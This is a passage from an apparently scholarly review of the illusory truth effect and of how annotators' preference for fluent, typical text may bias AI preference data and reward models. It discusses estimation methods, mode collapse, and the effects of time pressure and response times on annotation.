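If effort reduced the truth effect, people who habitually think things through might show a smaller one. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences*, looked for such differences in seven studies, six with trivia and one with political headlines. In the first, 207 psychology students took a 12-minute intelligence test, read 20 statements and returned five to seven days later to judge the truth of statements. They also completed thinking-style questionnaires with items such as "I enjoy intellectual challenges", which come close to measuring need for cognition. The other six studies recruited people online, and some used the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure thinking style.

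Every study found a truth effect, but across the studies there was no evidence that thinking style or cognitive ability changed it. The null result is better supported for thinking style, which the researchers measured in six studies with 1,996 people in total, than for cognitive ability, which they measured in three studies with 606. Samples of these sizes usually estimate a correlation to within about 0.04 and 0.08, respectively.

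One person's truth effect is difficult to measure. If someone judges ten repeated and ten new statements as true or false, the difference between the percentages judged true in each set has a standard error of about 22 points from chance alone, which is larger than the average truth effect. This noise weakens any correlation with other traits, so a modest relationship could exist even if the estimated correlation is precise and near zero.

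Intelligence could also have two opposing effects. De keersmaecker and colleagues point out that more intelligent people may take in statements better and remember them longer, which should make the truth effect larger. In an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, processing statements more deeply at first exposure increased the truth effect. If intelligent people are also better at questioning a feeling of familiarity, the two effects could cancel out.

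The first study also measured need for cognitive closure, which is the desire for a definite answer and dislike of uncertainty. People who want closure tend to seize on whatever information is available. Fatigue can temporarily increase this desire, so it could also increase reliance on ease of processing. However, students with a greater need for closure did not show a reliably larger truth effect. This is a single study of lasting differences between people, so it does not rule out an effect of being tired.

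### Warnings

People tend to underestimate how much repetition affects their own judgments of truth, as Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) note in a summary of earlier research. Motivation alone cannot correct a bias that people do not know they have. Warning them what to watch for could help.

Speckmann and Unkelbach describe a 2020 study by Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz that found a smaller truth effect when people were warned, before they first read the statements, that half would be false. A warning given just before they judged truth had no effect.

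The effect of timing suggests that the warning changed how people read the statements, rather than how much weight they later gave to familiarity. Someone who expects falsehoods may start judging each claim while reading it, and Ye and colleagues linked judging claims during reading to a much smaller truth effect. If so, the result provides little evidence about whether a motivated person can disregard how easy a statement is to process when judging it.

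An early warning does not remove the truth effect either. Speckmann and Unkelbach told all their participants before the first phase that half of the statements were false, and still found an effect of 12.6 points. Even specific advice about a statement can leave some of the effect. De keersmaecker and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Unkelbach and Greifeneder in which people learned the correct answer as they judged each statement, yet were still more likely to call repeated statements true.

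A warning can explain that repetition makes statements seem truer, rather than just say that some statements are false. In 2017, Nadarevic and Aßfalg gave people this explanation shortly before the truth judgments and asked them to avoid the bias. In their first experiment, the warning did not reliably reduce the truth effect. In the second, they added questions to check that people had understood the warning, as well as reminders during the task, and the truth effect was smaller but did not disappear. A bonus for accuracy does not teach people about the bias, but those who understand it and keep it in mind may be able to correct for fluency when they judge a statement.

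## Domain knowledge

People who know the answer do not need to judge a statement by how familiar it feels. For decades researchers assumed that repetition sways people only when they do not know the answer, but their experiments mostly used obscure statements and so had little chance of showing otherwise. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues tested the assumption in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) by adding statements that many people could check against memory.

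*A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes and reanalyzes Fazio and colleagues' second experiment, in which 39 participants judged 176 statements as true or false. Half of the statements were true, and half were ones participants had read earlier in the session. According to general-knowledge norms, people were likely to know the answer for half of the statements, such as "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and unlikely to know it for the rest, such as "Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett", which is false. Fazio and colleagues also tested what each participant knew. Repetition made statements seem truer whether or not people knew the answer.

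### Two models of the order of judgment

Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of how people combine knowledge with fluency. In the knowledge-first model, a person searches memory and, with probability K, finds the answer and responds correctly. If the search fails, the person relies on fluency with probability F and says "true", and otherwise guesses, saying "true" with probability G. The fluency-first model reverses the order. With probability F the person says "true" straight away, and searches memory only if that does not happen. The probability of calling a false statement true is therefore

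- (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G] if knowledge comes first
- F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G if fluency comes first

Suppose K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and F is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones. The table gives the share of "true" answers.

| | New, either model | Repeated, knowledge first | Repeated, fluency first |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| True statements | 90% | 92% | 92% |
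| Difference | 80 points | 80 points | 64 points |

The knowledge-first and fluency-first models make the same predictions for true statements, because knowledge and fluency both lead to the answer "true" whichever comes first, so only false statements can distinguish the models. If knowledge comes first, repetition makes people slightly more inclined to say "true" but no worse at telling true statements from false ones. If fluency comes first, repetition reduces that ability by a fifth.

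The fluency-first model fitted the answers well and the knowledge-first model did not, so Fazio and colleagues concluded that people sometimes neglect what they know. More than 800 later works cite the paper, but Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, knew of only a few that had retested its models. They also point out that F can reflect anything about repetition that leads people to say "true", such as fluency, recognition of the statement, or the coherence emphasized in the referential theory.

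### The case for knowledge first

Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, argued that the knowledge-first model had failed because Fazio and colleagues unnecessarily assumed the same K for true and false statements. A true statement is a good reminder of what a person knows because it closely matches what is stored in memory. Someone who knows that many desert animals sleep during the day will easily confirm that statement. To reject the claim that they sleep at night, the person has to recall the fact from a poorer reminder and then notice the contradiction.

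Shechter and Klauer therefore allowed K to be lower for false statements and fitted both models to seven existing data sets. The fluency-first model had usually fitted better before this change, but afterwards neither model was clearly ahead. For example, the fluency-first model fitted better for a study with children, while the knowledge-first model fitted better for a 2019 study by Fazio and colleagues.

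They then ran two experiments to distinguish the models. In the fluency-first model, people can answer "false" only when they are not relying on fluency, so repetition should remove the same proportion of "false" answers for every statement type. In the example above, it removes a fifth, so "false" answers fall from 90% to 72% for false statements and from 10% to 8% for true ones. Measured in percentage points, the truth effect should therefore be largest for statements that people would otherwise confidently reject. The knowledge-first model predicts a small effect for these statements, because people who retrieve the answer do not go on to use fluency.

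In the first experiment, 198 people judged 120 statements, a third of them true, a third false but plausible, and a third obviously false. The truth effect was 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for obvious falsehoods. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not, even when Shechter and Klauer let repetition add less fluency to the obvious falsehoods. Repetition still reliably increased belief in the obvious falsehoods, so knowledge weakened the effect without removing it.

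The truth effect can be smaller for implausible statements even if people don't consult their knowledge first. Suppose people's impressions of how true a statement is follow a normal distribution, and repetition always raises them by 0.2 standard deviations. Acceptance would then rise by about 8 percentage points for a statement that 50% of people accept when it is new, but by little more than 2 points for one that only 5% accept. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, modelled this kind of non-linear relation between impressions and answers. When they reanalyzed data from two earlier studies, the truth effect was usually larger for ambiguous statements.

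Shechter and Klauer's second experiment varied the available knowledge while keeping the statements the same. Before each statement, 126 students in Freiburg read either a helpful or an irrelevant sentence. For the false claim that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the helpful sentence explained that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not. Helpful sentences made students much better at telling true statements from false ones but did not reliably change the truth effect.

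The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the fluency-first model, but a test of fit rejected both (p = .001 for the knowledge-first model). One reason is that repetition had a larger effect on true statements (0.50 standard deviations) than on false ones (0.14, not reliable), the opposite of what both models predict. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the fluency-first model than for the knowledge-first model, and it does not support the idea that making knowledge more accessible reduces the truth effect.

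Schmidt and Heck compared the fluency-first and knowledge-first models in three experiments that varied the share of true statements in the judgment phase. This should change how often people guess "true" without changing what they know, which makes it easier to tell whether repetition shifts people's guessing or reduces their ability to distinguish true statements from false ones. The results supported reduced ability, as the fluency-first model predicts. But Schmidt and Heck could not reject the knowledge-first model once they allowed knowledge to differ between true and false statements, as Shechter and Klauer had done.

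The order in which people use knowledge and fluency is therefore still unresolved. In recent summaries, Ye and colleagues and Bowes and Fazio (2026, *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*) still describe the truth effect as persisting when people have relevant knowledge. This fits Shechter and Klauer's results, in which the effect was smallest for obvious falsehoods but still present.

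### Having knowledge and using it

A person may know a fact and still not think of it when reading a sentence that contradicts it. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (2020), Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh tested whether people use their knowledge more if they consider accuracy from the start. In four experiments, some participants rated how interesting each statement was when they first read it, while others rated how true it was. Everyone later rated the truth of repeated and new statements. The analysis covered only falsehoods, such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard."

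The last two experiments, with 68 and 89 participants, ended with a multiple-choice test that showed which facts each person knew. In the final experiment, participants also made their truth judgments two days after the first reading. The table gives the difference in truth ratings between repeated and new falsehoods on a six-point scale.

| First rating | Known, same day | Unknown, same day | Known, two days later | Unknown, two days later |
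|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Truth | −0.12 | 0.15 | −0.09 | 0.17 |

Knowing the right answer did not protect people from the effect if they had first rated the statements for interest. Among those who had first rated truth, the effect disappeared for falsehoods they could recognize but remained for those they could not. Neither negative figure differs reliably from zero. Rating truth also took longer, about 5.6 seconds per statement compared with 4.1 in the first experiment. If the extra time alone had helped, it should also have helped with the falsehoods people could not recognize.

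All participants were considering truth by the end, so asking about accuracy was not enough once a statement had become familiar. Slow retrieval probably does not explain this, because people in the deadline experiments could use simple facts within a second. Instead, the familiar claim may have felt right, and people may not have searched for anything that contradicted it. The leopard claim was not yet familiar at first exposure, so people thought of the cheetah more readily.

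Alternatively, people who had already called a statement false may have remembered that judgment and repeated it. Participants were told not to worry about matching their earlier ratings, but memory may still have influenced them. If memory is the main explanation, the experiments show that early checking helps because people remember the result, rather than because they later use their knowledge more.

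It is unclear how much early checking helps people who do not know the answer. In the second experiment, 99 students answered "true" or "false", and the effect was smaller even for unknown falsehoods when they had rated truth first (5 points instead of 12). There was no such reduction in the last two experiments, although early truth judgments were associated with a much smaller effect overall in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (Calvillo and Smelter, 2020) reports a reduction for news headlines in two experiments with 575 people.

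The second experiment also shows how weak "knowledge" can be in this research. The falsehoods that Brashier and colleagues classed as known contradicted facts that, on average, 58% of people in an earlier study had recalled. Students in the interest group accepted 46% of these falsehoods when they were new, compared with 55% of the unknown ones. If the students never knew the answers to the unknown ones, and guessed "true" at the same rate for both kinds when they weren't using knowledge, they used knowledge for only about one known falsehood in six.

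The students used so little of their knowledge that both models predict a substantial truth effect. Repetition increased acceptance of unknown falsehoods by 12 points. From this, the knowledge-first model predicts an increase of 10 points for known falsehoods, and the fluency-first model predicts about 14. The observed increase was 10 points, but its standard error was about 2 and the predictions are also uncertain, so the data from these 49 students cannot show which model is right. The calculation does show that a truth effect for supposedly known statements does not by itself prove that fluency overrides knowledge.

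Shechter and Klauer raised a related objection to Fazio and colleagues, who had counted a statement as known to be false if 60% of people in a norming study answered correctly. Testing each participant only partly solves the problem, because it is easier to choose the cheetah over the leopard when both are on the screen than to think of the cheetah while reading about the leopard.

Some people may use their knowledge without prompting. Brashier and colleagues describe their 2017 finding that repeating falsehoods that contradicted their knowledge did not sway older adults. They also cite a 2008 study by Song and Schwarz, in which more people overlooked the error in "In the biblical story, what was Joshua swallowed by?" when the font was easy to read, although they knew that the story is about Jonah. Difficult fonts did not help in the large replications with reasoning problems, so this result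 needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

### Questions instead of assertions

Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *“Questioning” the truth effect*, found that phrasing claims as questions reduced the truth effect even for obscure facts. This would be unexpected if early checking protected only people who know the answer. In their first experiment, 100 people read 20 largely unknown claims for 2.5 seconds each, then rated the truth of those claims and 20 new ones. Half of the participants saw statements, such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", in both phases, and half saw the same claims as questions. The truth effect was 0.87 standard deviations for statements and 0.24 for questions, which was not reliably different from zero.

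Repetition made people respond faster to both statements and questions, by about 0.7 seconds on average, with no reliable difference between the two. Repeated questions therefore also seem to have become easier to process, but people were less inclined to treat that ease as a sign of truth. Mattavelli and colleagues suggest that repetition is a reasonable sign of truth for assertions, but that hearing a question repeatedly gives little reason to think the answer is yes.

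That explanation works best when people see questions at the time of judgment. In the second experiment, with 325 people, one group first read questions but later judged ordinary statements. Their truth effect was also greatly reduced, though still reliable. They must have stored something different during the first reading, perhaps a memory that nobody had asserted the claim, or a weaker link between, say, lithium and Bolivia. A third experiment, with 235 people, confirmed that questions reduce the effect when the same person sees both questions and statements.

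Calvillo and Harris reported a similar benefit in 2023 for headlines that people already knew to be true or false. They proposed that questions make people focus on accuracy and so use what they know. This cannot be the whole explanation, because people in the later experiments had little relevant knowledge to use. Phrasing a claim as a question can therefore reduce reliance on repetition even among people without expertise, but a smaller truth effect does not make them better at identifying which obscure claims are true.

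### Judgments that no fact settles

People have no stored answer for many judgments. K is then zero in both models, so the probability of saying "true" is F + (1 − F) × G whichever process comes first. With the earlier values, repetition raises acceptance from 50% to 60%, whereas the knowledge-first model predicts a rise of only 2 points for a well-known falsehood. If this carries over to opinions, fluency should influence them especially strongly.

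The usual evidence for a truth effect with opinions comes from a 1989 study by Arkes and colleagues. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023) reports that about 55 articles cite the study as support, although the relevant test did not reach significance and Arkes and colleagues never tested opinions separately.

Riesthuis and Woods ran three new experiments with 552 people in total. In the first two, participants decided from the wording whether each statement expressed a fact or an opinion. "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s", for instance, counted as an opinion. In the third, participants only sorted statements by topic. Participants in all three experiments later rated how truthful repeated and new statements were.

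After sorting statements by topic, people rated repeated opinions as more truthful than new ones, just as they did with factual claims. When they had identified statements as opinions, there was no evidence that repetition affected truth ratings for either general opinions or social and political ones. When the analysis included only statements that participants had labelled correctly, they rated repeated general opinions as less truthful than new ones.

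The reversal does not necessarily mean that people learned to resist fluency. Participants had labelled only the repeated sentences as opinions, and they may have given those sentences low truth ratings because they thought opinions could not be true. It is also unclear whether the results apply to judgments of quality, because Riesthuis and Woods asked how truthful the opinions were, not whether participants agreed with them or found them well expressed.

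A firm view on a subject does not reliably protect people from the effect of repetition on belief either. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* found this effect in people who accept the science that such claims dispute.

Experts could still have an advantage where there is no fact to recall, because they know what to look for. An experienced editor can notice that an argument skips a step or that a paragraph repeats the previous one, and can weigh this alongside how smoothly the text reads. The evidence on whether this reduces experts' reliance on fluency is indirect. Brashier and colleagues cite a 2018 study by O'Connor and Cheema in which professors gave higher grades when they taught the same course again, and judges on *Dancing with the Stars* gave higher scores in later seasons. If evaluating becomes easier with practice and judges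 mistake that ease for quality, experience could make experts more generous rather than more accurate. But teaching and dancing may also improve over time, and this ease comes from practice at judging, not from the fluency of a particular performance or text.

Mistaken reliance on fluency is also harder to identify in judgments of style. Clear writing is easy to read, so an editor who prefers the easier of two texts may be applying a sound standard. The same is true of preference annotators comparing equally correct answers that differ only in how they are written. A useful experiment would have experts and novices rate the same texts while varying ease of reading through something unrelated to the writing, such as letter contrast or prior exposure to the text. If experts' ratings changed less than novices', that would suggest that expertise reduces reliance on misleading fluency while leaving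 people free to value clarity.

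## How annotators' preference for typical text is measured

Experimenters can vary fluency directly, but annotators compare AI outputs that differ in many ways at once, so researchers have to estimate from the text how easy or familiar each output is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, used the text's probability under a base model, a language model trained to predict text but not trained on human preferences. Such a model assigns high probability to conventional wording and content. Zhang and colleagues cited research on familiarity and fluency and proposed that annotators have a typicality bias in favour of such text.

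### Estimating the bias

Their model of what annotators reward is

reward = true usefulness + α × log-probability under the base model + noise

The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. A positive α means that annotators favour the more probable of two equally useful answers, while an α of zero means there is no typicality bias.

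To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed to compare equally useful answers. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness, and found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then used the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, averaged per token (a word or part of a word), to predict which answer was rated more helpful. In a second analysis, they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

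| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 |

An odds ratio of 1.42 means that an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair has about a 59% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. In the matched pairs, one standard deviation is a difference of about 0.6 in average log-probability, which makes each token about 1.8 times as probable on average. Although α is smaller in the full set, the odds ratios are higher because its pairs differ about twice as much in typicality.

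### What else could produce a positive α

Two equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be rambling, incomplete or badly organized, and those flaws may also make it less probable under a base model. If unmeasured quality adds k units of reward for each unit of log-probability, the regression estimates roughly α + k, where α is the true typicality bias. If k were 0.3, for example, an estimate of 0.57 would reflect a true bias of only 0.27.

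There is some evidence that k is positive. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to create pairs of short stories by the same language model that differed in predictability but not in quality. Making the model choose unlikely words more often produced less predictable stories, but in a blind reading of four pairs, these stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while the ordinary ones all scored 5. The researchers also paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and two of the four less predictable stories they read contained breaks in logic. Across both methods, they judged the more predictable story better in six of eight pairs. The sample is tiny and the researchers were the only raters, but the results show how difficult it is to vary typicality alone.

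Answer length may also contribute to α. Later tokens have more context before them, so longer answers may have a higher average log-probability. The regression has no term for length, so if annotators also consider longer answers more helpful, α would partly reflect that preference.

Even with quality and length held constant, probability under a model is only a stand-in for felt ease, though a reasonable one. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compared several measures of readability with people's eye movements. Surprisal, the negative of log-probability, tended to predict reading ease best. But surprisal from larger language models predicts reading ease less well, even though these models predict text better. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that word frequency helps predict reading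 time even after accounting for a model's surprisal, and that it helps more when the model is more powerful. A model with 405 billion parameters is therefore a questionable choice for measuring how easily an annotator reads.

Zhang and colleagues examined four other preference datasets, using five smaller base models. They sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. These comparisons did not control for correctness, so they are weaker evidence of bias than the HelpSteer estimates.

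Two details suggest that felt ease does not fully explain the relationship. Larger models had slightly higher rates than smaller ones from the same family, by one to two percentage points on average. If ease of reading produced the relationship, smaller models should predict preferences better, since they predict reading times better. Also, the judgments in one dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people. Its rates were 57.5% to 60.2%, compared with 51.6% to 56.4% for a dataset of human judgments about summaries. The datasets differ in other ways, and GPT-4 may have acquired human preferences in training. Still, judgments made without a human reader can evidently show a preference for probable text.

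### How the bias reaches a trained model

When developers train a language model on this reward, they usually penalize it for departing from the base model. The size of the penalty is β. In theory, the best balance between the two makes the probability of an answer proportional to its base probability × e^(reward/β). Substituting the equation for reward gives

trained probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × e^(true usefulness/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

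The bias therefore raises base probabilities to a power γ greater than 1, which makes probable answers even more probable. A smaller penalty strengthens the effect. When two answers are equally useful, the second factor cancels. If the base model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%, a ratio of 1.5, the ratio after training is 1.5^γ.

| γ | Size of the bias | More typical answer | Less typical answer |
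|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α = 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | α = β | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | α = 2β | 77% | 23% |

When many answers are about equally good, as with jokes about coffee, typicality acts as a tie-breaker. With a large enough γ, the model produces nearly the same joke every time, a loss of variety that researchers call mode collapse.

These figures are only illustrative, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a 200-token answer, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.57/200, or about 0.003, for the whole answer. If β is 0.1, γ is only 1.03, and the split between the two answers moves from 60:40 to about 60.3:39.7. For single-token answers, the same α and β give a γ of 6.7 and a split of 94:6.

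A per-token bias can still have a large effect on style. Suppose a base model uses each of two equally useful styles half the time, and answers in the more conventional style have an average log-probability 0.6 higher. The bias then multiplies the odds of that style by e^(0.57 × 0.6/0.1), or about 30, and the trained model uses it about 97% of the time. This assumes the reward model learns exactly the bias the regression describes, which the HelpSteer analysis did not test.

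Some evidence suggests that reward models favour familiar words. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten openly available reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models overvalued generally more frequent tokens. However, developers build reward models from pretrained language models, so this preference may come from pretraining rather than from annotators. A word's general frequency also differs from its probability in a particular answer.

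Typicality bias is also only one possible cause of mode collapse. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists others, including the penalty for diverging from the base model, which can amplify majority preferences, and the fixed templates that developers use to format conversations. Some of the narrowing happens before models learn from preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable stories from each of two model families were to the other family's base model. After supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example answers, the stories were 9.2% less surprising per token in one family and 24.9% less in the other. After preference training, these reductions were no larger, at 7.0% and 24.0%. However, the stories kept becoming more predictable to the fully trained model of their own family, so preference training may have narrowed the writing in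 a way that a model from another family does not detect.

### Does pressure increase the bias?

The dual-process prediction is about how α changes with working conditions. It can be written as

α = α0 + α1 × pressure

where pressure is 0 for an unhurried annotator and 1 for a rushed one. α0 is the bias without pressure, and α1 is how much pressure adds. If haste makes annotators rely more on typicality, α1 is positive. The HelpSteer estimates are averages over whatever conditions the annotators worked in, so they reveal nothing about α1.

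No published study appears to have estimated α1 or an equivalent, though some recent papers propose related effects. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and recommends reviewing unusually fast annotations. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) is closer in form because it predicts that an annotator's condition changes what they prefer. It hypothesizes that the longer people are exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer replies that validate the user unconditionally. This hypothesis concerns distress and emotional tone, and has little bearing on haste or typical text.

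An experiment could randomly assign annotators to work with or without a time limit and estimate α in each group. Comparing the two estimates would not be enough, though, because haste also makes choices more random. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, in which the log-odds of choosing an answer are 2 × threshold × the speed at which evidence accumulates. A hurried annotator who lowers the threshold therefore gives less weight to everything, including typicality. The invented figures below illustrate the problem.

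| | Weight of quality | Weight of typicality | Typicality relative to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Rushed, same relative reliance | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Rushed, greater relative reliance | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the estimated α falls from 0.57 to 0.45 even though typicality now matters more relative to quality. Pairs of equal quality cannot show this relative change, because they give no estimate of the weight of quality. The experiment would also need pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and ideally the less typical answer would be better in half of them.

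The experiment would also have to be large. With 6,874 pairs, the standard error of α was 0.07. If that many pairs were split equally between two groups, the difference in α would have a standard error of about 0.14, so the experiment would have a 90% chance of detecting an α1 of about 0.45, nearly as large as α. Detecting an α1 of 0.15 would take about 63,000 pairs, or about 16,000 if the pairs differed twice as much in typicality.

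### Why response times cannot settle it

It would be cheaper to sort existing annotations by response time and check whether fast choices favour typical text more. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, but some newer ones do. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), for example, logged 2,100 judgments in each of two datasets, with median times of 47 and 48 seconds. But people can be fast or slow for reasons unrelated to time pressure, which makes any such difference hard to interpret.

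Fast choices can look biased toward typical text simply because close calls take longer. In the diffusion model, evidence accumulates faster when an annotator has a strong preference, so the answer comes sooner. Suppose nobody is rushed, the threshold is 1, and each annotator gives quality a weight of 1 and typicality a weight of 0.5. Typicality then strengthens the preference for the better answer when that answer is also the more typical one, and weakens it otherwise.

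| Pair | Speed towards the typical answer | Average time (arbitrary units) | Choices of the typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer is better | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.60 | 95% |
| Typical answer is worse | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.92 | 27% |

Fast choices would favour typical text more often than slow ones, even though all the annotators give typicality the same weight and work without pressure. A researcher who did not know which answers were better could mistake this pattern for a positive α1.

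Annotators take longer over difficult cases. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) reports on an educational assessment task in which three people made each scoring decision. Decisions that split them two to one took 0.93 standard deviations longer than unanimous ones, after adjusting for each person's usual speed.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, found a smaller difference in preference annotation. They recruited 300 people to compare 1,000 pairs of AI responses, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except where participants moved the mouse, which allowed the researchers to record what they read and for how long. Participants who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than those who agreed (338 against 315 milliseconds per word) and had moved between the prompt and responses slightly more often.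 Slow reading can therefore be a sign of a hard choice rather than of greater care.

Participants who agreed were more likely to re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to switch back and forth between the two responses. A log of total times would not distinguish an annotator who spent extra time re-reading from one who spent the same extra time switching. These are correlations from an unusual interface that some participants found slow, so they do not show that re-reading improves judgment.

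Participants in the same study also often skipped the ends of responses, especially those they rejected. The share of the text they read was unrelated to agreement, so skipping was not necessarily careless. An annotator may need only the first paragraph to see that a long answer is bad. Time per word would then make the judgment look rushed, while total time might make it look slow because the answer was long. Skipping also affects measures of typicality, because the average log-probability of a whole answer includes words the annotator never read.

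Finally, annotators differ in speed. In the educational assessment task, their median times ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a similar spread for much longer texts. Seven people judged the same 60 pairs of stories, with median times from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest, an English major and professional reader, kept a steady pace, and their judgments did not distort the overall result. Comparing fast and slow annotators could therefore mean comparing experts and novices.

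Researchers can remove stable differences in speed between annotators by comparing each person's judgments only with that person's other judgments. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) did this in *ResponseRank*, where they trained a reward model by treating faster choices as stronger preferences. In simulations, where response times depended on preference strength, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. It performed poorly with response times from MultiPref, a dataset of judgments by 227 crowdworkers, even when Kaufmann and colleagues compared judgments within each annotator and grouped texts by length. They concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in that dataset.

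The method worked with a different signal, so the method itself was not the problem. When Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators to measure the strength of preference, the reward model's score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. They suggested that response times were uninformative because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and justify their choices. A recorded time may therefore include much work besides the choice itself.

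Echenique and colleagues had better results with response times, but they tested their method on simulated data and on choices between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later. In their main analysis, they also assume that everyone uses the same threshold. Time pressure would probably change the threshold, so a method that assumes this cannot alone distinguish a rushed annotator from one with a strong preference. Randomly assigning time limits avoids the problem, because the rushed and unhurried groups would then have equally difficult pairs and equally fast readers on average.

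### Model judges

Developers also use language models as judges, which removes human haste and fatigue but may leave a preference for typical text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges gave higher scores than people did to text that the judges could easily predict. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training creates this preference by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models from base model to finished assistant. When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, training did not raise any judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, however, so it could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Training had clearer effects on other habits. When asked which story was more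 creative, the finished models favoured longer stories more strongly than their base models did and were more influenced by the order in which the stories appeared. The researchers could not produce suitable pairs to test whether judges prefer the more predictable of two equally good texts. They also tested only small models judging fiction, so larger models judging factual answers may behave differently.

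## Time limits and working pace in preference annotation

Paid annotators have much longer for each judgment than the rushed participants in the deadline experiments, but they also have much more to read. In recent studies, comparing two AI answers typically took between 47 seconds and seven minutes. Whether that amounts to time pressure depends on how long the answers are and how much checking they need.

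### How long annotators take

The shortest times come from *PERSONAJUDGE*, in which 32 professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies. The medians of 47 and 48 seconds cover the time from starting an item to the final choice, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. The averages were 57 and 56 seconds. The paper mentions no time limit, so the annotators probably worked at their own pace. They also knew they would later have to explain their choices aloud while watching a replay, which may have slowed them down.

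Longer answers take more time. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, recorded 419 seconds per comparison when annotators read a deliberately difficult question and two long answers. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the time rose only to 455 seconds, so most of it seems to go on reading and deciding. Even at this pace, annotators agreed only moderately on which answer was better, with a score of 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

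Experts can be much quicker. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to evaluate legal documents written by Claude Opus 4.6 under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The study's guidelines allowed up to 20 minutes per comparison, but the median was 1.92 minutes. That figure understates the time needed for a first reading, because each set of three comparisons used the same three documents, so a lawyer had already seen both documents by the third comparison.

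All these times are far longer than the 650 to 1,000 milliseconds that Nadarevic and colleagues typically gave rushed participants to judge a trivia statement. But that limit began only after participants had read or heard the statement. In the first experiment, they had 3.65 seconds in total for a sentence of about ten words, or roughly a third of a second per word.

The *PERSONAJUDGE* annotators probably spent about half as long per word. The replies they judged came from the same public dataset that de Langis and colleagues used, where an average item had 356 words, including the prompt. If the two samples were similar in length, an average of 57 seconds per item is about a sixth of a second per word. Laboratory deadlines cut the time for answering, whereas a limit on annotation mostly cuts the time for reading and checking. A null result with one kind of limit is therefore weak evidence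 about the other.

### When a limit leaves no time to read both answers

Adults typically read English prose silently at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, a 356-word item takes 89 seconds to read once. The *PERSONAJUDGE* annotators would have had to read about 370 words a minute to get through all of it in 57 seconds. They more likely skipped some of the text, as de Langis and colleagues observed in their own participants.

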